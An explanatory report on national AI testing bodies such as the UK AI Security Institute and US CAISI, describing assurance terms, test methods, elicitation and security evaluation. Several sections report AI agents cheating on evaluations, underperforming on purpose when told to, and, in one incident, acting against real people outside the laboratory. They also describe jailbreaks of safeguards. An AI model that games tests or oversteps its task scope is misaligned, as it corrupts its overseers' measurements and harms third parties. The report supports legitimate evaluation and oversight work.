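# National bodies that test AI models and accredit assessors: what they do and how to design them

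## What these national bodies are and the vocabulary of assurance

A national AI testing body is a state organisation that tests AI models, evaluates their security, approves the private organisations that check AI companies, or does several of these. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both date from November 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT. They work mainly on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, so they deal mostly with the few companies that train such models, called developers.

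The British body grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. That November, as the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. The US Commerce Department announced its own AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 (Brookings, *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, 2025). The US institute followed from an executive order by President Biden and was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency.

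The American institute had no models to test until August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST announced the agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Three months later the institute published an evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brookings reports that the testers used publicly available "jailbreak" methods to get past the model's safeguards, which are meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests.

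### Why governments wanted their own testers

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave two main reasons for creating a state institute. First, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that had built them, where no outsider could verify the results, and the companies had no common standard of quality. Second, testing whether a model would help somebody make a weapon requires knowledge about weapons that states keep secret, so the department argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security". It also hoped that the institute could act as a go-between for rival companies, since competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can tell one another.

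The complaint that developers test their own models is an argument for an independent tester, but not necessarily a state one. METR, a private research institute in Berkeley, tests whether models can copy themselves and act on their own, and Apollo Research, a private organisation in London, looks for deceptive behaviour. The weakness of private testers, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), is that the big developers can limit their access or stop using them. The need for secret knowledge is a stronger argument for a government laboratory, although governments clear private contractors for secret work in other fields.

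### Spread and changes of name

Other governments followed quickly. The European Commission set up its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. Japan established its institute in February 2024. Singapore gave the job to an existing research group, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and Canada founded an institute in November 2024. That month the US launched an international network of these bodies with ten founding members. Two of them, France and Australia, were among the countries that had yet to announce an institute, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site. Marta Granados Hernández, writing in 2026 for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, also lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as having institutes.

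Both original bodies dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025. The British government announced the change to "AI Security Institute" on 14 February and, according to eWeek, explained that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into CAISI (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*).

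The American body has since changed its name again. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). By 12 October, CNA was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). It is the same unit of the Commerce Department, and its work from June 2025 until that autumn carries the name CAISI. The British institute kept its name in 2026, but in July the government broke up the department that had founded it and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*).

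### Who vouches for a kettle

People who write about AI testing borrow most of their terms from older industries and often use them loosely. An electric kettle is a good example for learning what the terms mean.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new kettle. It sends a few samples to a laboratory, where engineers measure how much current leaks into the casing and how hot the handle gets, and check what happens when the kettle boils dry. This is an evaluation, a test of what the product does or how well its protections hold. It produces measurements, and judging whether they are good enough is a separate task.

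An audit checks whether a manufacturer meets a stated requirement. Suppose the rules require a check of the earth connection on every kettle that leaves the factory. An auditor visits the factory, reads the records and watches the line to find out whether the workers check every kettle or only one in fifty. A factory that skips the check can still send the laboratory three perfect samples, so a good evaluation cannot replace an audit. An audit cannot replace an evaluation either, because a well-run factory can still make a badly designed kettle.

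Certification is a statement that something meets a standard. If the measurements fall within the limits and the factory is in order, the laboratory (or a separate certification firm) issues a certificate that this model of kettle meets a named safety standard. An engineer can measure leakage current without a standard, but nobody can certify the kettle until a standard sets how much leakage is allowed.

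The manufacturer pays for all this, which gives a shopper some reason to doubt the laboratory. Accreditation is the usual way to address that doubt. An accreditation body sends its own experts to the laboratory to watch the staff work, check the instruments and look for conflicts of interest. If satisfied, it formally finds that the laboratory is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work, so accreditation for testing kettles does not cover lifts. The accreditation body assesses the laboratory and does not certify the kettles themselves.

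Designation, which some laws call licensing, is a government regulator's decision that a laboratory's certificates count for legal purposes, so that a kettle with one may go on sale. Regulators commonly rely on accreditation, which is a judgement about competence, when deciding whether to give a laboratory this legal role. But a regulator can refuse an accredited laboratory, and a legislature can write a designation scheme that doesn't use accreditation. In EU law, a laboratory that a member state has designated is called a notified body.

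The regulator relies on the laboratory's measurements instead of repeating the tests, and on the accreditation body to vouch for the laboratory's quality. It keeps for itself the power to order a dangerous kettle off the shelves. The whole sequence, from the manufacturer's own tests to the person using the kettle at home, is called an assurance chain, and nearly everyone in it depends on work they did not see.

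In AI, the developer corresponds to the manufacturer and the model to the kettle. An assessor, an organisation separate from both the developer and the state, does the work of the laboratory or the auditor. The two cases differ in two ways. First, kettles have agreed limits, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined its institute's evaluations as systematic assessments that are not a pass/fail test and set no conditions for release. Without a pass mark there is nothing to certify, however good the measurements. Second, the state stands behind the private laboratories that test kettles, whereas AISI and CAISI are government laboratories whose own staff test the models.

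Even official sources mix up "certify" and "accredit". An article from Singapore's Economic Development Board, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), uses "certify" in its headline and "accredit" in its opening sentence. "Accredit" is the better word because the scheme is meant to recognise competent testers.

### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

A national body might test models itself. It might write the methods and standards by which others test, or approve the assessors who do the testing, or enforce rules against developers. Newspapers tend to call any organisation that does one of these an AI safety watchdog, which hides how differently governments have divided the work. This is how five bodies describe their present tasks:

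| Body | Tests models | Writes methods and standards | Approves assessors | Enforces rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Yes, by agreement with developers | Yes: methods, open-source tools, proposals for international standards | None listed | No |
| US CAISI (now CAISSI) | Yes, by agreement with developers | Yes: guidelines, and help for industry with voluntary standards | None listed | None listed |
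| EU AI Office | Yes, with a legal power to obtain access | Yes: benchmarks, guidance, codes of practice | None listed | Yes |
| Japan AISI | Not a stated role; it supplies guides and a free tool | Yes | None listed; a subgroup works on conformity assessment | None listed |
| Singapore AISI | Yes, as leader of national testing work | Research on methods and advice on policy | No; the AI Verify Foundation has this job | None listed |

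The UK's AI Security Institute is mainly a tester and research laboratory. It says it tests leading systems before and after launch, advises policymakers and publishes tools such as Inspect, its software for running evaluations. Its role in standards is growing. In 2026, 10 Downing Street promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Enforcement has never been part of its remit. The founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe" and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one.

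A tester without powers can still change what a developer releases. Granados Hernández writes that the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025. Her account is admiring, and the fixes depended on OpenAI's willingness to make them.

CAISI has a similar mixture of tasks. NIST's current description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign models. The centre writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards, so a developer that ignores them breaks no rule. NIST also mentions agreements with private evaluators, but such an agreement is not a finding that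 the evaluator is competent.

Outsiders can currently learn more about how CAISI thinks testing should be done than about what its tests have found. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on particular AI systems no longer appeared. Guidance on methods still comes out. For example, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using a model.

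The EU AI Office is the only one of the five that can punish a developer. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the office's tasks, which include model evaluations, benchmarks, codes of practice and investigating possible breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers of the most advanced models have had duties under that law since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

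Of these bodies, Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) comes closest to only writing methods. In *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), it describes its role as supporting the government, acting as a hub for domestic work on AI safety and helping to build international consensus. It mostly publishes guides, including one on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. In September 2025 it released a free software tool that lets others run evaluations based on those guides. It also has a subgroup on conformity assessment, the general term for checking things against stated requirements, but this is still some way from a scheme that approves anyone.

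The column for approving assessors has the fewest entries, and Singapore is the only one of the five countries where an organisation other than the national testing body has clearly taken on the job. The Singapore AISI says in *About Us* that it drives the country's AI evaluation and testing work, but the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, is responsible for accrediting testing firms. A minister announced the foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, and it was due to open by the third quarter of the year. The foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes the programme as the first of its kind in Asia.

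The British and American bodies still depend on developers agreeing to be tested. AISI disclosed in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, only organisations inside the US could use the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The following month, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the announcement did not name all the models under test.

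## How a government body tests a frontier model

Testers do much of the work of an evaluation before they see the model. They need to get the developer's permission, decide which dangers to look for and prepare the tasks in advance, because a developer close to a release may leave them very little time. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the procedure in detail. Later publications by AISI and CAISI show how much of it still applies.

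### Getting access

A government body needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, whereas anyone with an account can test one already on sale. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's article *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* counted five major developers that let the US government test models early. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

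Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. A refusal to discuss nerve agents doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, and a determined user may find a way past the refusal. AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The American agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can use secret information about weapons. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the classified work presumably relies on other agencies. Experts from these agencies can join evaluations, and they give CAISI feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

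AISI's list of what a tester needs is longer. It wants the version of the model the developer will release and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. It wants to switch safeguards on and off, give the model extra training, and talk to the engineers who know the model best. It also asks developers not to log its tests, since a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them. To protect developers' secrets, AISI gives each company and each exercise a code name and limits information to staff on named lists.

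Testers often get less than this. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI has not said which developers supply models without safeguards. When AISI studied how models reason about cheating, it had to leave out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked full access to their written reasoning. The institutes have responded by negotiating for more, and the 2026 agreements suggest some success, but outsiders can't check the terms. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

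A government body can test an open-weight model without an agreement with the developer, because anybody can download the model's files. CAISI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers and chose its own tests.

### Choosing the risks

In 2024 AISI looked at four areas: misuse for chemical, biological or cyber attacks; effects on society, such as manipulation; the ability to act without human oversight; and the strength of safeguards. It chose them because the possible harm was large and because a government might know something that other testers did not. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, but NIST also tells it to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models.

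A risk area is too broad to test directly, so AISI starts with a specific harm and works backwards. It asks who might cause the harm, which steps that person would have to take and where a model could help. If the concern is misuse by a novice, the test prompts should sound like a novice's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations. In the long term, AISI aims to specify in advance which test results would count as crossing a danger threshold.

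The most common mistake at this stage is to leave an area untested. AISI found that a model's performance can differ greatly between branches of cyber security, so a low score in one is weak evidence of low ability in the others. Testers can also pick the wrong models. AISI used training compute as a rough guide to which models to test, and admitted that this could miss dangerous ones.

### Building the tasks

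Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. AISI has private sets in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Another AI model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts, and the testers compare its marks with those of human markers.

Many risks depend on whether a model can act, and questions only measure its knowledge. To assess these risks, testers turn the model into an "agent" by connecting it to software tools and letting it work through a problem over many steps. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to break into a target computer and find a hidden string of characters. In a cyber range, it has to work its way through a whole simulated network. AISI also asks models to write laboratory protocols and has them marked out of ten, where a score below five means that an essential component is missing. It then had some protocols carried out in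 a real laboratory to check the marks.

Some tests need people because they can't be marked automatically. Expert red teamers probe a model in conversation. Uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Both methods are closer to real use than automatically marked tests, but they take so long that AISI can apply them to only a few topics.

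Tasks commonly fail in three ways. The answers to a public test may already be on the internet. A task may be so hard that every model scores zero, so evaluators can't tell when one is getting close to solving it. AISI therefore awards partial marks or splits the task into milestones. Or somebody may set up the task incorrectly and make it impossible to solve. This apparently small error later caused AISI a good deal of trouble.

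AISI tries to find such faults early by "preregistering" its evaluations. Before a model arrives, staff write down the method, the scoring and the human comparisons, and draft the report with the kinds of claim they expect to make. This saves time later and makes it harder for them to choose a flattering or alarming analysis after seeing the results.

### The shortage of time

To cope with short deadlines, AISI designed three tiers of testing. It described them in 2024 as work in progress:

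| Tier | What the testers do | When they use it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | For a quick first look | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | When light tests suggest a relevant increase in ability | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | After a large jump in ability or a worrying standard test | Several weeks |

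Testing a model at all three tiers could easily take more than a month, and a developer may not wait that long. AISI therefore proposes preparing everything beforehand and possibly doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier version that resembles the final model. It conceded that nobody yet knew how to define "similar enough". Testing in tiers also risks missing problems, because if a light test wrongly finds nothing, testers will have no reason to run a better one.

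In July 2026 AISI was still warning that pressure to keep up with faster releases could make it hard for outside testers to verify their results.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers try different prompts and settings, train the model further on similar problems, bypass its safeguards, or build a "scaffold", which is software that gives the model tools and lets it make repeated attempts. These methods can matter as much as the choice of model. On SWE-bench, a public set of software problems, AISI found that the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the best model using a basic scaffold.

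Test results also depend on how much computing power a model may use. Testers normally cap the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) an agent may use on a task. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the cap changes a model's measured ability and even how fast the whole field appears to advance. CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro up to a million weighted tokens on its cyber tasks, while one of AISI's cyber ranges allows 100 million. The tasks are very different, but a score always depends on the token budget and scaffold as well as the model. In a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

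A low score may reflect the testers' limits rather than the model's. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker would reach, and it said in the Trends Report that it may generally underestimate that ceiling. It therefore puts more effort into elicitation where the potential attacker is skilled and well funded. This helps, but a failed attempt to elicit a capability is still much weaker evidence than a successful one. Testers can also overestimate a model by practising on the test questions, so AISI uses separate tasks for elicitation and for the final measurement.

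A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but that it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously.

### Running the tests

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so AISI normally runs every task ten times. Its software keeps a transcript of what the agent wrote and did. These transcripts have become essential because agents often reach the correct answer by the wrong method.

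AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported that every model it checked tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. Agents searched the internet for solutions, or attacked the computer running the test instead of the intended target. Asking the agents about it afterwards didn't work well, because they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses another AI model to flag suspicious transcripts, and its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a result. AISI knows of no successful cheating that has got into its published scores, though reviewers could have missed kinds of cheating they don't recognise.

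Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman looked for the same thing in CAISI's old transcripts and found that agents had solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. On an internal test of known software flaws, the figure was 4.8%. Agents in that test had crashed the target server by flooding it with traffic, and the automatic marker had accepted this as a successful use of the flaw. An error of five percentage points could change the ranking of two similar models. They recommend reading transcripts, closing loopholes and writing clear rules into the task.

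Besides spoiling a measurement by cheating, an agent with internet access can harm people outside the laboratory. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), testers had carried out 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters turned off. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

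The testers had made mistakes. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. But agents also went beyond the task's scope in runs with correct instructions, so bad set-up only partly explains the behaviour. AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding live monitoring, as well as checks that every task has a solution. In October NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. These include strict limits on which network addresses an agent can reach and a way to shut it down quickly, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

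### Comparing the model with people

A model's score of 60% means little without a human score to compare it with. On AISI's questions, human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored about 1.6 times as high as the experts, or roughly 61%.

AISI rates the difficulty of cyber tasks by the years of experience a person would normally need to complete them. The Trends Report, which draws on tests of more than 30 models, found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring more than ten years' experience. AISI also sorts tasks by how long they would take an expert. Models succeeded on fewer than 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and on more than 40% by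 mid-2025. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and in 2026 AISI reported that the pace had increased.

An uplift study makes the most direct comparison. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean that about 54% of the model group did, which is a large effect but less than 4.7 times the success rate.

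Human baselines are less reliable than they look. The task lengths are experts' estimates rather than measured times. For its science baseline, AISI accepted professionals it considered equivalent to PhD holders, including people with four or more years in biosecurity policy, who may never have worked in a laboratory. Results also depend on whether the participants could use the internet, how long they had and whether anyone paid them to try hard. A model that beats experts at answering questions may still fail at practical work. AISI's agents could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to join them in the right order.

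### What 12 out of 40 means

Even a well-built test with good elicitation and no cheating leaves some uncertainty, because the number of tasks is small. Suppose a model is supposed to get stronger safeguards if it can solve 40% of tasks of a certain kind, and it solves 12 of the 40 that testers give it. Its score of 30% is below the threshold, but with so few tasks, its true success rate could still be 40% or higher.

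But the 40 tasks are only a sample of the tasks that somebody could have written, and another 40 would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval to work out how different. They consider each possible true success rate *p* and ask whether a model with that rate could easily have produced the score they saw. With *n* tasks, about 95% of scores should fall within this distance of *p*:

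1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

On 40 tasks, a model with a true rate of 40% would normally score within about 15 percentage points of that rate, or between 25% and 55%. The observed 30% is inside that range, so 40% is a plausible true rate. A model with a true rate of 50% would normally score at least 34%, so 50% is not plausible. Repeating this check for every possible rate gives a range of plausible true rates from about 18% to 45%.

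The interval includes the 40% threshold, so the test has not shown that the model is below it. A model whose true rate was exactly 40% would solve 12 or fewer tasks about 13% of the time. With only 40 tasks, the whole interval falls below the threshold if the model solves nine or fewer, and above it if the model solves 23 or more. Any result from 10 to 22 is inconclusive.

Somebody therefore has to decide what happens when the interval includes 40%. A cautious rule would require stronger safeguards unless the whole interval was below 40%, while a lenient rule would require them only if the whole interval was above it. A result of 12 out of 40 would lead to stronger safeguards under the cautious rule but not the lenient one, so it is best to choose the rule before the test, when nobody knows which developer it will favour.

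More tasks would narrow the interval. A model that solved 30 out of 100 tasks would have an interval from about 22% to just under 40%, while one that solved 120 out of 400 would have an interval from about 26% to 35%. Running the same 40 tasks ten times each also gives 400 results, but not the same precision. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs improve the estimate of the first, but a danger threshold is normally about the second, which needs new tasks. The interval also doesn't account for weak elicitation or undetected cheating, so the real uncertainty is wider than the calculated interval.

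### Reporting to the developer

AISI aims to report to the developer before release, while there is still time to change the model. The most useful findings are specific, such as an attack that gets past the safeguards or a type of harmful request that the model answers. The developer can then fix the fault and let AISI test the model again. If the developer refuses, it is up to regulators and legislators to decide what happens.

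Deciding how much to tell the developer is difficult. The developer needs enough detail to believe the result and fix the problem, but the institute doesn't want to reveal its full method. Findings that involve national security are even harder to share, and in 2024 AISI was still working out how to disclose them.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards are improving. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain harmful requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the newer model's safeguards as the older one's. Government testing may have contributed, but developers were also working on the problem, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

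### What the public sees

Most results stay private. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that the institute had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The Trends Report gives combined results, avoids ranking developers and withholds the details of dangerous tasks. Secrecy has good reasons, since a published task can help someone cause harm or be used to train models, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. AISI became more open in 2026, when it published cyber evaluations of named models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

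CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields. These are some of the results, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (not public) | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 |
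| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |

CAISI combined the benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, give or take 28, against 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

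CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was level with American ones that were only two months old. The choice of tests could explain the difference, since the table shows a small gap on familiar science and mathematics tests and a large one on PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which matters because an American agency with instructions to assess international competition might seem partial. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The least reliable number in the table is DeepSeek's 32% on cyber tasks, which CAISI estimated from only some of the tasks.

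The British and American institutes later tested another Chinese model together, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It came out on 16 July 2026, and they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. The way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. They based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, almost the same number as in the worked example, and warned that the estimate's confidence interval was wider than those of the other models.

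The benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it can exploit them. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Given Kimi K3's result of 0 out of 41, the Wilson formula puts the upper limit on its true success rate at about 9%, so the gap is too large to be luck.

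The institutes also ran the model ten times on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed all 32 steps once. The two most reliable models had finished six and seven times out of ten. Because ten attempts are very few, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 2% and 40%, and seven successes with a rate between 40% and 89%.

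Even one success shows that the model can carry out the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in. They added that the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise an agent for setting off alarms.

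## How a government body evaluates security

The tests of Kimi K3 measured what the model could do for an attacker, which is one part of a security evaluation. A government also needs to know whether the developer's safeguards would stop an attacker from getting that help, and whether the developer protects the model well enough to prevent theft.

Even strong safeguards offer little protection if the developer's computers are easy to break into. A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it not to refuse.

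### What the model could do for an attacker

To measure capability, testers reduce or switch off a model's safeguards and record how often it succeeds at tasks an attacker would want done. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports typical results from AISI. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level cyber tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. It also completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, in two of ten attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had yet completed.

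*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on what the model can do. It makes more cautious claims about how far the demonstrated ability carries over to other settings.

A government tester's main advantage is access to classified information. A chemist without a security clearance can judge whether a model's answer is correct, but may not know whether it supplies the step at which real weapons programmes fail. An intelligence agency has some idea of what foreign hackers can already do, so it can better judge whether a model would add to their abilities. Special access to models is a smaller advantage, because OpenAI has also let a private testing firm, Irregular, work with reduced safeguards.

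### How well the safeguards resist misuse

Testers switch the safeguards back on and try to get past them. They test both the model's trained refusals and the system around the model, such as the filters that screen requests and answers. They then list the attacks that worked, ideally with a measure of how much effort each one took.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or roughly one success for every 29 attempts. An attacker can keep trying, and if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attackers may do better because they also learn from their failures.

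Even experts find some requests hard to judge, because the same answer can serve a good or a bad purpose. CAISSI and the data company Scale AI built a test called DualChem from 600 such questions in chemistry. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. They answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered anyway. The test measures both capability and safeguards, but a high refusal rate would not necessarily be a good result, since many people who ask these questions are doing ordinary chemistry.

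A state may learn from police and intelligence work how criminals misuse models, and can base its tests on what it learns. If an attack works on one company's model, the state can also try it on a rival's and warn both companies. A private assessor would find this harder because it usually owes its client confidentiality.

### How well the developer prevents theft

In a security evaluation, the testers examine the developer's organisation. They check who can copy the weights, which outside networks the computers holding them can reach, how the company vets its staff, and whether anybody would notice a large transfer of data. Much of this is an audit, but a team can also stage a break-in, with the developer's permission, to see how far it gets. The evidence is a list of weaknesses, with no obvious equivalent of a pass rate.

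Governments have published much less about how they evaluate security than about how they test models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, which directs the defence and energy secretaries and the heads of the intelligence agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The work could include joint testing and technical support. Developers can choose whether to accept this help, and it doesn't include an inspection that they could fail.

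A state's advantage over private assessors is probably greatest in security. Its intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is planning a theft, whereas a private assessor sees only what is visible on the client's own network. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also expects companies that cooperate to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

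### Executive Order 14409

The main American scheme for security evaluation covers only cyber capability. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of departments 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for access to models.

The benchmark is a secret process for assessing how good AI models are at cyber attack and defence. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its model did.

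Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cyber security and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to the model so they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

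In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release to the trusted partners, so the government gets access first, then the partners, then the public. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release.

Anthropic had already done something similar with Claude Mythos, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The company delayed the model's release after discovering how good it was at finding software flaws, and gave a preview to 150 organisations involved in cyber defence so they could repair their systems before attackers had the same tool. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for government access, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

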